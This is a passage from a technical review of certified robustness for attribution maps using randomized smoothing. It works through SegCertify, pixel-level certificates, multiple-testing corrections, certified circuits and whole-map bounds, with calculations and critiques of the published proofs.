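If p_B = 1 − p_A, this is again σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The Φ⁻¹ scale matters most when the vote is nearly unanimous, because the radius it gives grows without limit as p approaches 1. Salman and colleagues also prove a cruder bound on the change in p(x) itself, which never certifies a radius above about 0.63σ. Cohen and colleagues show that their radius is the largest that these probabilities alone can guarantee. For any larger perturbation δ, a classifier with the flat boundary from the proof has the same probabilities at x but a different majority at x + δ.

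The gradient map of the two-pixel ReLU network from the first section has such a boundary at the line x₁ = x₂, where all the importance moves from one pixel to the other. At (1, 0.99), noise with σ = 0.15 leaves the first pixel ahead with probability 0.519, so R = 0.15 × 0.047 = 0.007, which is exactly the distance to the line. At (1.3, 0.9), the first pixel is ahead with probability 0.97 and R is 0.28, again the exact distance. For a curved boundary, the certified radius would usually be smaller than the true distance.

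### One vote per pixel

Segmentation networks give every pixel in an image a class, such as road, car or sky. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) extended the certificate to these networks in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. They first considered two simpler approaches, but both fail because of a few unstable pixels.

One approach treats the whole segmentation as a single class, so two noisy copies agree only if they agree at every pixel. In a toy test by Fischer and colleagues, 99 of 100 components had the same error rate, and the remaining one had a rate five times as high. If the shared rate is 1%, all 100 components are right on only 35% of noisy copies, which is less than a majority. The other approach certifies each pixel separately and reports the smallest radius, so one pixel that switches between two classes makes the certificate useless for the rest.

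Their solution is to leave the unstable pixels out. They fix a vote threshold τ of at least one half. If fᵢ is the class that the network gives pixel i, the smoothed output is

- class c, if fᵢ(x + ε) = c with probability greater than τ;
- ⊘, meaning abstention, if no class reaches that probability.

All pixels that keep a class share the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ). A pixel with a probability much higher than τ could have a larger radius, but sharing one radius allows a single statement about the whole picture.

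The certificate rules out a change from one class to another, but not a change from a class to an abstention. This is slightly weaker than the theorem as Fischer and colleagues state it, which has the smoothed output, abstentions included, staying the same throughout the ball. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, for example, a perturbation of size 0.10 could lower a pixel's probability for its class from 0.76 to 0.52. The class would still have a majority, but recomputing the certificate at the perturbed image would give an abstention. To stay above 0.75 throughout the ball, the probability would have to be 0.91 at the original image. Cohen and colleagues had noted the same weakness for classifiers and suggested certifying a smaller radius that leaves a margin.

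### SegCertify line by line

Nobody can compute the true probabilities for a large network, so Fischer and colleagues estimate them from random samples. Their algorithm, SegCertify, takes the image, the noise level σ, the threshold τ, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and an error rate α. Its steps are:

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of the image, run the network on each, and count how often each pixel gets each class.
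2. Draw n new noisy copies and count again.
3. For each pixel i, take the most frequent class in the first set as the guess ĉᵢ.
4. Let nᵢ be the number of copies in the second set on which pixel i gets the class ĉᵢ.
5. Compute the p-value of pixel i: the probability of nᵢ or more votes out of n if the true probability of class ĉᵢ were exactly τ.
6. Give all the p-values to a multiple-testing correction, which decides which pixels pass at the overall error rate α.
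7. Replace the guess with ⊘ at every pixel that fails.
8. Return the remaining classes and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

The two sets of copies must be separate because a class may lead in one set partly by chance, and testing it on the same copies would count that chance as evidence.

Cohen and colleagues' algorithm for classifiers estimates the highest lower bound on p that the samples support and converts it into a radius. SegCertify only tests whether each pixel's p is greater than τ. A pixel with almost unanimous votes then gets an extremely small p-value, which makes it easier to test many pixels at once.

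SegCertify guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, every pixel that keeps a class has a true probability above τ for that class. It does not guarantee that every pixel with a probability above τ keeps its class. A pixel may get ⊘ because its true probability is too low, because the first guess was wrong, or because n copies gave too little evidence.

The number of copies already mattered in the toy test. With n₀ = n = 100, SegCertify abstained more and more as the common error rate rose towards 10%, although the 99 good components were still far above τ = 0.75. With 1,000 copies in each set, it certified nearly all of them. The test is a likelier cause than the wrong first guesses that Fischer and colleagues mainly blame. With 100 components and α = 0.001, a component needs 93 votes out of 100, and one with a 10% error rate gets that many only about a fifth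 of the time. Wrong first guesses can't explain the abstentions on the good components, since a class with a probability of 0.9 practically never loses a vote among 100 copies.

SegCertify lost little accuracy on real photographs. Fischer and colleagues trained a segmentation network on noisy images and tested it on 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. At full resolution, the network labelled 91% of pixels correctly without smoothing, and 88% with smoothing at a certified radius of 0.17. The smoothed network abstained on 11% of pixels.

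### Treating a map as a segmentation

An attribution map consists of real-valued scores, not classes. Anani and colleagues turn it into a segmentation with two classes. Given a map h(x) with N pixels, they sort the scores and define

- hᵢᴷ(x) = 1 ("important"), if pixel i is among the top K per cent;
- hᵢᴷ(x) = 0 ("not important"), otherwise.

They call this step sparsification. The printed definition restricts K to values between 50 and 100. This is evidently a mistake, since the experiments use values from 5 to 50. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying a map by a positive constant does not change the result. Methods that produce small scores therefore gain no advantage, whereas they could under Kiourti and colleagues' distance-based metric.

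The certified map follows from Fischer and colleagues' rule:

- 1, if hᵢᴷ(x + ε) = 1 with probability greater than τ;
- 0, if hᵢᴷ(x + ε) = 0 with probability greater than τ;
- ⊘, otherwise.

For each noisy copy, the user computes a complete attribution map and sparsifies it. The user then takes a vote across the 100 sparsified maps at each pixel. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the base map of a single image.

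Anani and colleagues measure robustness by the share of pixels that do not abstain:

%certified(x) = (number of pixels with output 1 or 0) / N.

For example, if 20,000 of the 50,176 pixels get 1, 22,000 get 0 and the rest get ⊘, %certified is 84%. If every pixel gets ⊘, it is 0%.

The same idea also works for explanations other than maps. *Certified Circuits*, a 2026 follow-up described on the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' page for Alaa Anani, looks for the neurons in a network that handle a given concept. It draws random subsets of the example images, certifies the result against edits to the set of examples, and leaves out neurons whose selection is unstable. The resulting circuits were up to 91% more accurate than the baselines' and used 45% fewer neurons.

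### Why 75 votes out of 100 are not enough

By default, Anani and colleagues use σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75, n = 100 and α = 0.001. The radius is

R = 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.101,

which they round to 0.10. It might seem that a pixel then needs the same class on more than 75 of the 100 noisy copies. But τ applies to the true probability, and a pixel whose true probability is exactly 0.75 gets 75 or more votes 55% of the time. The test must make such accidents rare. If X is the number of votes for a class with a true probability of 0.75, the chance of k or more votes is the binomial sum

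P(X ≥ k) = Σⱼ₌ₖ¹⁰⁰ C(100, j) · 0.75ʲ · 0.25¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ,

where C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of 100.

For a single pixel, the chance of a false certificate would have to be at most 0.001, which requires 89 votes. But an image has 50,176 pixels, and testing each one at that error rate could produce about 50 false certificates. The usual remedy is to limit the probability of any false certificate in the whole map, which is called the family-wise error rate.

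The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the error rate by the number of tests. Each pixel must have a p-value of at most

α/N = 0.001/50,176 = 1.99 × 10⁻⁸.

The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it stays within 0.001. This holds even when the errors are related, as they are here because all the pixels share the same 100 noisy copies.

For k = 96, the binomial sum has five terms:

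| Votes j | C(100, j) · 0.75ʲ · 0.25¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ |
|---|---|
| 96 | 1.553 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 97 | 0.192 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 98 | 0.018 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 99 | 0.001 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 0.00003 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 1.76 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is just below the limit. Adding the term for 95 votes, 9.94 × 10⁻⁸, raises the total to 1.17 × 10⁻⁷, about six times the limit. A pixel therefore needs the same class on at least 96 of the 100 copies. In the same study's grids of four images, which have 200,704 pixels each, it needs at least 97.

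Anani and colleagues refer to Fischer and colleagues' sampling procedure but don't name a correction for multiple testing. They probably used Bonferroni, as *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) did a year earlier.

Fischer and colleagues prefer Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's and gives the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/N, the second with α/(N − 1), the third with α/(N − 2) and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the default case, 95 votes are enough once at most 8,546 pixels remain, which requires 41,630 pixels, or 83% of the map, to have passed with 96 votes or more. For 94 votes to be enough, 97% must already have passed. The difference was also small in Fischer and colleagues' street scenes, where Bonferroni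 raised the share of abstentions by at most 0.3 percentage points when the network worked at one resolution, and by 1.7 points when it combined several.

A third option, for users who can tolerate some wrong pixels, is to control the probability of k or more errors instead of one or more. The simplest version raises the limit for each p-value to kα/N. Allowing 501 wrong pixels, about 1% of the map, would lower the number of votes required from 96 to 93.

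### What the strict test does to the results

With 96 votes required, many pixels abstain although their true probability is well above τ. The binomial formula gives the chance that a pixel passes:

| True probability of the class | Chance of 96 or more votes |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.000002% |
| 0.85 | 0.04% |
| 0.90 | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 44% |
| 0.98 | 95% |

In practice, a pixel's class must be stable on just over 95% of noisy copies for the pixel to have an even chance of passing. The radius is still the one for 75%, because 96 votes out of 100 are only enough to establish 75% at this level of certainty. A low %certified can therefore mean either that a method's maps are unstable or that their pixels are fairly stable but 100 copies are too few to show it.

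When Anani and colleagues raised τ from 0.60 to 0.75, certified localisation improved for nearly all methods, so they chose 0.75. At 0.95, every method's score fell to zero, which they rightly attribute to the number of samples. A class with a true probability of exactly 0.95 wins all 100 votes 0.6% of the time, so even a unanimous vote cannot meet an error rate of 0.1%. With the Bonferroni correction, 100 samples cannot certify any pixel once τ exceeds about 0.84.

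The choice of K also affects how %certified should be interpreted. If a method ranked the pixels at random on every copy, almost none would be certified at K = 50, because each pixel would be important half the time. At K = 5, each pixel would be unimportant 95% of the time, so about 44% of the map would be certified as "not important". With more copies, this share would approach 100%. At small values of K, %certified therefore means little unless the pixels certified as important are counted separately. Anani and colleagues' charts show the two classes in different shades, and the certified pixels shift from important to unimportant as K falls.

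### The design of the comparison

Anani and colleagues applied this procedure to the twelve methods on five ImageNet classifiers. Four are convolutional networks: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152 and VGG-11. The fifth is the transformer ViT-B/16, on which they did not test CAM or LRP. Counting both layers, there are 116 combinations of method, model and layer.

Because each certificate takes so many maps, the evaluation used only 100 images, drawn at random from the ImageNet validation images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified with high confidence. This selection was meant to ensure that the top-ranked pixels were evidence for the correct class. The results therefore provide little evidence about images that the networks classify with low confidence, where someone might most want an explanation.

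To measure localisation, they also built 100 two-by-two grids for each method. Each grid combines four images of different classes into one 448 by 448 pixel picture, so a correct map for one class should mark only that class's quarter. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels certified as important and recording how far the network's confidence fell.

| Setting | Default | Other values |
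|---|---|---|
| Certified radius R | 0.10 | 0.17, 0.22 |
| Share of important pixels K | 50% | 30%, 25%, 10%, 5% |
| Vote threshold τ | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.95 |
| Noisy copies n | 100 | none |
| Error rate α | 0.001 | none |

Anani and colleagues increased the radius by adding more noise, not by raising τ. At τ = 0.75, the radii of 0.17 and 0.22 correspond to σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.33. A method that does worse at a larger radius is therefore explaining noisier images, while the number of votes required stays at 96. The comparison across all five models used K = 50, 30 and 10, and the example pictures went down to K = 5. Some of these pictures overlay the certified maps for several values of K, with the smallest K on top, to recover a rough ranking of the important pixels.

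## What the pixel certificate covers and what it costs

At the default settings, the certificate guarantees that, with probability at least 99.9% over the random noise, every pixel marked 1 or 0 has a majority of votes for that class at the original image and at every image within an l2 distance of 0.10 from it. It does not cover the ordinary map of a single image or the network's label.

### A majority, not a repeat certificate

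Within the radius, a certified pixel keeps its majority class, but its vote share can fall below τ, so a new certification may abstain. Anani and colleagues state the theorem in the stronger form used by Fischer and colleagues, which rules out new abstentions. The proof doesn't support the stronger form, because it applies the classifier theorem to each pixel, setting p_A = τ, and that theorem concerns only the majority class.

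This difference affects the scores. Anani and colleagues write that %certified and Certified GridPG also keep their values within the radius, but that doesn't follow. Suppose every pixel has a true vote share of 0.76 and the same perturbation is the worst one for all of them. With unlimited copies, %certified is 100% at the original image and 0% at a distance of 0.10, where every share is 0.52. With 100 copies, a pixel needs a share of about 0.991 at the original image to have a 50% chance of passing after the worst perturbation.

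The guarantee is stronger than the printed theorem in another respect. Barring sampling errors, if two images are within 0.20 of each other, no pixel is certified as important in one map and unimportant in the other, although one map may abstain where the other does not. For such a contradiction, the pixel's share of "important" votes must fall from above τ to below 1 − τ. That is a drop of more than 2Φ⁻¹(τ) on the Φ⁻¹ scale, so the images must be more than 2R apart.

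### The ordinary map and the label

The certificate covers only the smoothed map, so an attacker can still change the ordinary one. Suppose a network's ordinary map reverses inside a ball of radius 0.001, centred 0.01 away from the image. Almost no noisy copies fall inside the ball, so the votes and the certificate stay the same. But moving the image by 0.01 to the centre of the ball reverses the ordinary map.

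The noisy copies are also much further from the image than the radius. With σ = 0.15, a typical colour value moves by 38 grey levels out of 255, and a typical copy lies at a distance of 58. Fischer and colleagues trained their segmentation networks on noisy images to prepare them for such noise. Anani and colleagues describe no such training for their five classifiers, so some of the votes may come from copies that the network no longer labels correctly.

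The votes concern only the ranking of pixels, so the label could change within the radius while every certified pixel keeps its majority. To certify the label too, a user could count a copy's vote for a pixel only if the network also gives that copy the original label. If the probability that a copy gets both the original label and the pixel's class is above τ at the original image, it stays above one half throughout the ball, and so does the probability of each separately. This takes at most one extra forward pass per copy. But with 96 votes required out of 100, five copies with a different label would make every pixel abstain.

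The usual radius can be wrong if the copies with a different label are discarded and the vote is taken among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, give an example on a number line. They add noise with σ = 1 to the point −0.1 and keep only the draws below −1, which have label 0, and those above 1, which have label 1. Label 0 gets 57.6% of the kept draws, which the usual formula turns into a radius of 0.19, but the majority changes at 0, only 0.10 away. The formula fails because the share among kept draws is a ratio, and its denominator, the probability of keeping a draw, also changes as the centre moves.

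Using shares of all the draws, 18.4% and 13.6%, gives a radius of exactly 0.10. Khilji and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary filter, shares of the kept draws alone do not guarantee any positive radius. The usual formula still holds if the kept region is convex, but the region where a deep network gives one label generally isn't.

### How small the radius is

The table puts the radius in scale for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1.

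| Change to the image | l2 norm |
|---|---|
| one colour value, by 25 grey levels | 0.10 |
| 650 colour values, by one grey level each | 0.10 |
| **default certified radius** | **0.10** |
| **largest certified radius in the study** | **0.22** |
| rounding every value to the nearest grey level | about 0.44 |
| every value, by one grey level | 1.52 |
| one pixel, from black to white | 1.73 |
| every value, by eight grey levels | 12.2 |

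The default radius covers a change of one grey level in only 0.4% of the values. Resizing a photograph usually produces fractional values, and rounding them to save the file changes the image by about four times the radius. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues could change each value by up to eight levels, a total change of up to about 120 times the radius. The certificate covers only a small part of the imperceptible perturbations that Anani and colleagues use to motivate it.

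More noise alone would not solve this. To cover a change of one grey level in every pixel at τ = 0.75, σ would have to be 2.26, more than twice the range from black to white. Raising τ instead, while keeping σ at 0.15, would take about 10²⁵ noisy copies. Raising both could conceivably cover one grey level, but not eight. With σ = 0.5 and about 15,000 copies, a one-level change is within the radius for pixels that keep their class on more than 99.88% of the very noisy copies.

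These figures assume that the noise is added to pixel values between 0 and 1. ImageNet classifiers normalise their input, dividing each colour value by a standard deviation of about 0.225. Researchers usually add the noise before this step, but Anani and colleagues don't say in the paper which order they used. If they added it afterwards, the radius of 0.10 would be only about 0.023 on the table's scale.

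### The cost of the votes

A certified map takes 100 times as much computation as an ordinary one. For the Gradient method this is 100 forward and 100 backward passes. RISE uses 6,000 masks on each of 100 noisy copies, or 600,000 forward passes per image. At 2,000 images a second, that would take five minutes. For the study's 100 images, RISE needs 60 million passes per model at the input layer, and another 60 million for each further noise level. Changing K or τ requires no more passes, because the user can threshold the same maps differently.

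RISE could take less compute. Fischer and colleagues point out that their theorem does not require the underlying function to be deterministic, so it also holds for maps made from freshly drawn masks. Using 600 masks per copy would reduce the total to 60,000 passes and keep the guarantee valid, though the noisier maps would probably lead to more abstentions.

SegCertify's separate first set of copies, used to choose which class to test, is also almost unnecessary here because a map has only two classes. Testing both on the same copies hardly changes the error rate, since a pixel with a true share of 0.75 for one class practically never gets 96 votes for the other.

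The number of copies n limits how high τ can be. Even a unanimous vote passes the Bonferroni correction only if τⁿ ≤ α/N, so

n ≥ ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ).

For N = 50,176 pixels and α = 0.001, the formula gives these minimum numbers:

| τ | Radius at σ = 0.15 | Copies needed for a unanimous vote to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 62 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 169 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 346 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 1,765 |
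| 0.999 | 0.46 | 17,723 |

The formula also accounts for a result on street scenes. With 300 copies, Fischer and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed. For their images of about two million pixels, the formula gives a limit of 0.931.

Researchers have tried to reduce this computation for classifiers by weakening the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the votes with a quick test, such as whether the network's top score exceeds a cutoff. It sets the cutoff on a sample of unlabelled images so that, on average over future images, there is at most a 5% chance that the test approves a label that a perturbation has changed.

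At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 forward passes each. The faster test accepted 56% with 51 passes each, 50 of them to choose the label. When Zargarbashi and colleagues used ordinary smoothing on the rejected images, the share rose to 72%, with 829 passes per image. A similar method for attribution maps could limit the average share of wrong pixels over many images, but it would not guarantee any particular map. The user would still need many noisy copies of the image to compute the smoothed map.

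### What a random map would score

A method that ranks the pixels at random on each copy is a baseline for %certified. Its certificates are correct because no perturbation changes the probabilities, but they contain no information about the image.

| K | Probability of "not important" | %certified, 100 copies | %certified, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0% | 0% |
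| 10 | 0.90 | 2.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 44% | over 99.9% |

At K = 10, using ten times as many copies would raise the random map's score from almost 0% to almost 100%. Values of %certified at small K are therefore comparable only at the same n, and even then they need a random baseline. Dividing the number of pixels certified as important by the number in the top K per cent would give a more informative figure. The random map scores 0 on this measure at every K in the table. Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients would also score close to 0 on the example pictures, because Anani and colleagues found that both methods abstained on almost all of the top pixels there.

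A map that never changes poses the opposite problem, because it scores 100% on both measures. At the final layer of the convolutional networks, Gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest %certified of all methods, and their maps were nearly constant. In some grids at K = 50, every pixel was certified as belonging to the bottom half. This is impossible under the printed definition, because half the pixels must be in the top half on every copy, so not every pixel can be in the bottom half on more than 75% of copies. The code probably counts tied scores as unimportant, in which case a completely uniform map gets a perfect score.

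### The same vote on parts of a network

If the unstable parts of an explanation are also the misleading ones, abstention might remove misleading parts as well as mark uncertainty. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on circuits, the sets of neurons or connections in a network that handle one concept. The usual algorithms score each neuron on a set of example images and keep the highest-scoring neurons. Changing a few of the images can change the circuit.

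To certify a circuit for "digital watch", they start from 50 photographs of that class and delete each one with probability 0.6, so that a run sees about 20 of them. After 1,000 runs, a neuron belongs to the certified circuit if the data show that its probability of selection exceeds τ = 0.95. They leave out neurons that abstain. The certified radius is a number of insertions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples:

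r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋,

where p_del is the probability of deleting an example and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula follows from a short argument. If two sets differ by r edits, a run deletes all the affected examples with probability p_delʳ, and the edits then make no difference. A neuron's probability of selection can therefore fall by at most 1 − p_delʳ. It stays above one half if τ − (1 − p_delʳ) > ½, which rearranges to the formula. With p_del = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. As with pixels, the theorem promises that the certified result stays the same, but the proof shows only that the majority does.

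To test a circuit, Anani and colleagues set all other channels in the network to zero and measured accuracy on images of the circuit's class. These are the results for ResNet-101:

| Test images | Whole network | Usual circuit | Certified circuit | Share of channels, usual → certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% → 34% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% → 34% |
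| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% → 27% |
| ImageNet-C, blurred images | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% → 42% |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the 1,000 classes | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% → 42% |

The largest relative gain over the usual circuit is 56%, on ImageNet-A, well below the 91% on the institute's page. Averaging alone doesn't explain the gains, because a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs improved on the usual circuits but did clearly worse than the certified ones. Abstention also appeared to remove the right neurons. For "digital watch", the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while the removed ones mostly responded to hands and wrists.

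The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that labelled every image "digital watch" would score 100% on that class. The 98% score on ImageNet-O suggests that this kind of bias explains part of the accuracy, because those images show objects outside the network's classes and the circuits can't have recognised them correctly. The ImageNet figures also come from the same photographs used to find the circuits. On ViT-B/16, the best accuracies of certified and usual circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

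The largest radii raise a different doubt. For the language model GPT-2 Small, the study reports circuits stable under up to 59 edits, with p_del = 0.99 and 100 example prompts. At these settings, a run keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs keep none. If these empty runs selected nothing, no connection could reach τ = 0.95, so the procedure must handle them in some other way that the paper doesn't describe. If it redraws them, it filters its samples, as in Khilji and colleagues' example, and the argument above would cover about 33 substitutions rather than 59.

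Certifying circuits takes much less computation than certifying maps, which requires a new map for every noisy copy of an image. For circuits, the scores need computing only once, because deleting a photograph doesn't change the scores for the others. As a result, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds instead of 1,007.

The two kinds of abstention also remove different things. Neurons for wrists drop out because only some photographs of watches show a wrist. Adding noise to a single photograph doesn't remove the wrist, so if the network relies on it, the wrist pixels may well be certified as important.

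## Certificates for a whole map

Researchers certified whole attribution maps well before Anani and colleagues certified single pixels. Most of the earlier certificates bound one number per image, which measures how similar the map stays when the image changes by up to a given distance. The number may be the share of top-ranked pixels that stay at the top, the cosine of the angle between the two maps, or the distance between them. Anani and colleagues object that such bounds do not capture the robustness of individual pixels, give the user nothing to look at, and can be strongly affected by a few unstable pixels.

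### The overlap of the top K

Levine and colleagues certify how many of the K highest scores stay among the K highest, where K is a count, not a percentage. They average a map with scores between 0 and 1 over noisy copies of the image. The limit on how fast a vote can change also applies to these averages, because a score of 0.7 has the same average as a vote that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

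Suppose one smoothed score a is larger than another, b. As with two competing classes, the gap between them can close by at most 2ρ/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale when the image moves by up to ρ. So a stays at least as large as b if

L(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ b.

Let h₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th largest smoothed score. At least i of the top K scores then stay in the top K if

L(h₍ᵢ₎) ≥ h₍₂K₋ᵢ₊₁₎.

Take six pixels with smoothed scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and let K = 3, σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.05.

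| i | i-th score | L of that score | Score at rank 7 − i | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.836 | 0.05 | yes |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.644 | 0.15 | yes |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.340 | 0.40 | no |

Two of the top three pixels are therefore certain to stay in the top three. If only one stayed, two pixels from ranks 4 to 6 would have to replace the others, and at least one of them would come from rank 5 or 6. But the table shows that neither of those pixels can overtake the first or the second. If either entered the top three, the first and second would also be there, which contradicts the assumption that only one stayed.

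The theorem as printed uses rank 2K − i, but its proof supports the condition given here, which uses 2K − i + 1. For i = K, the printed condition compares a score with its own lowered value, so it can never certify that the whole top K stays. With ρ = 0.03, L(0.60) is 0.442, which exceeds 0.40, so all three pixels stay.

### Why plain SmoothGrad fails

In practice the user has only q noisy copies, and every average carries an estimation error. Levine and colleagues allow for an error of

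c = √(ln(2n/(1 − p)) / 2q)

in each of the n scores, where p is the probability that all the estimates are this accurate. For the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet image and p = 0.95, the 50 copies usually recommended for SmoothGrad give c = 0.395. The certificate subtracts c twice, so two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 must differ by at least 0.79 before it can separate them. With 8,192 copies, c is 0.031 and the necessary gap is 0.062.

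SmoothGrad failed even at that. Levine and colleagues scale each gradient map so that its largest value is 1, so a few extreme gradients probably push nearly all the other scores towards 0. A version that averages squared gradients did worse still, with its best certificate covering 0.023% of the top K, or about seven of 30,106 values.

Their remedy, Sparsified SmoothGrad, sparsifies each noisy map before averaging, as Anani and colleagues later did. Each pixel's average is then the share of noisy maps that mark it as important, and these shares spread over the whole scale. A relaxed variant keeps graded scores but clips the top 1% to 1, and its certificates were almost as good. Without the clipping, they certified almost nothing, which supports the explanation about extreme gradients.

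Levine and colleagues tested the certificates on 64 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, taking the top fifth of the colour values as K. The sparsified maps had substantial certified overlaps, but at a radius of only 0.03, which is enough to change 58 colour values by one grey level each.

A map with a weak certificate can still resist attack. In attacks on the maps of small CIFAR-10 photographs, the relaxed variant resisted better than SmoothGrad but only about as well as the squared-gradient version, which had almost no certificate. The proof compares pairs of scores, so methods that spread their scores out get stronger certificates, whether or not their maps are harder to change.

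Levine and colleagues also certified single entries of the map, which qualifies Anani and colleagues' claim to the first pixel-level certificates. If an entry's median rank over the noisy copies is within the top share s, it stays within the top s/L̂(½) of the smoothed map, where L̂ is L with the estimation error included. This is because in each copy exactly a share s of the entries receive a vote, so only a limited number can have a high average. With 8,192 copies, σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.03, an entry with a median rank in the top 10% is certain to stay in the top 35%.

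The same count bounds a pixel's rank under the newer pixel certificate. A pixel certified as important at the 10% level keeps a majority of votes throughout the ball. Fewer than 20% of pixels can have a majority, so the pixel stays in the top 20% by share of votes. At the default level of 50%, the argument gives a bound of 100%, which doesn't restrict the pixel's rank.

### A bound from differential privacy

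Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomised computation can reveal about one person's record. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, treat a small change to an image like a change to one record. They measure how easily someone could tell two distributions P and Q apart by the Rényi divergence,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α], for α > 1.

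Their argument has three steps:

1. If two images are at most L apart in l2 norm, Gaussian noise makes their noisy copies hard to tell apart, with a divergence of at most αL²/(2σ²).
2. No further computation on a noisy copy can increase the divergence. One such computation is to make an attribution map, rescale its scores to add up to 1, and draw one pixel with those scores as probabilities. The chance of drawing pixel i is then its average score mᵢ, so the two averaged maps, read as probability distributions, obey the same limit.
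3. Suppose the user wants to rule out the loss of k₀ or more of the top k pixels. The attacker's cheapest way to cause that loss is to make the last k₀ scores inside the top k equal to the first k₀ scores outside it. This requires a divergence of at least

ε(α) = −ln(2k₀·m̄ + the sum of all other scores),

where m̄ is a generalised mean of the 2k₀ scores involved, ((1/2k₀) Σ mᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)). Any perturbation smaller than σ√(2ε(α)/α) is then safe, and the user can choose the α that makes this largest.

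Liu and colleagues describe their bound as significantly tighter than Levine and colleagues', but in the six-pixel example it gives a smaller radius in l2 norm. To guarantee that two of the top three pixels stay, their privacy argument gives a radius of 0.075, while Levine and colleagues' argument gives 0.155, or 0.097 with the index as printed. Liu and colleagues made their comparison in l∞ norm, which limits the largest change to any single value. Converting an l2 certificate to l∞ divides its radius by about √n, or 388 for an ImageNet image.

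To avoid this loss, Liu and colleagues replace Gaussian noise with noise that has a flatter peak and thinner tails. They report guaranteed overlaps of 67%, 51% and 27% for changes of up to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in every value, respectively. The proof does not support these figures, because it computes the divergence for a single noisy value and applies the result to the whole image, although the divergences of independent values add up.

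The guarantee is false for maps in general. Suppose an attribution method gives one map for images above a certain average brightness and a completely different map for those below it. With noise of 0.1 on each of 150,528 values, the average brightness varies by only about 0.0003 across noisy copies. Brightening every value by 0.03 can therefore change the map on practically every copy, and the old and new maps may not overlap at all. The argument is sound for l2 attacks with Gaussian noise.

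The measured gain does not depend on the proof. Liu and colleagues attacked gradient maps of photographs from the VOC2007 dataset, changing each value by at most 8/256, and compared their averaged maps with Sparsified SmoothGrad. With 50 copies, their maps kept about 10% more of the top pixels. With 15 copies, the overlap was 60.8% for their maps and 47.7% for Sparsified SmoothGrad, and with five copies their overlap was more than twice as large.

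Ties probably explain much of the advantage at small numbers of copies. A sparsified map averaged over five copies has only six possible scores, so thousands of pixels tie and their order is arbitrary. Liu and colleagues give each rank its own score on a smooth curve, which breaks most ties. They also aimed the attack at the plain gradient map and ran both smoothed methods on the altered image, which is an easier test than attacking the smoothed maps.

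### The cosine between two maps

*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) bounds the cosine similarity of two smoothed maps, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Each map is an average over noisy copies of the image, drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around it. When the image moves by ε, the ball moves with it. The part that the old and new balls share contributes equally to both averages, so only the parts outside the overlap can change the map.

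Let h be the smoothed map, M an upper limit on the length of any single map g, V_S the volume of one ball, and V_U the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two balls. The smoothed map can change by at most M·V_U/V_S. From this, Wang and Kong derive

cos(h(x), h(x + δ)) ≥ ‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + M²V_U²/V_S²).

Two balls of radius r whose centres are ε apart share a fraction I_z((d + 1)/2, ½) of their volume, where d is the number of input values, z = 1 − ε²/(4r²), and I is the regularised incomplete beta function. With r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5, this fraction is about 90% in two or three dimensions, but about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ in 150,528 dimensions.

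The reason is that the length of a noise vector drawn from a high-dimensional ball is spread over all its dimensions. Uniform noise from a d-dimensional ball of radius r behaves almost exactly like Gaussian noise with σ = r/√d. For r = 3.5, σ is 0.009, or about two grey levels per colour value. A shift of 0.5 is 55 times the noise's standard deviation along the direction of the shift.

Wang and Kong report these lower bounds for Integrated Gradients on ImageNet:

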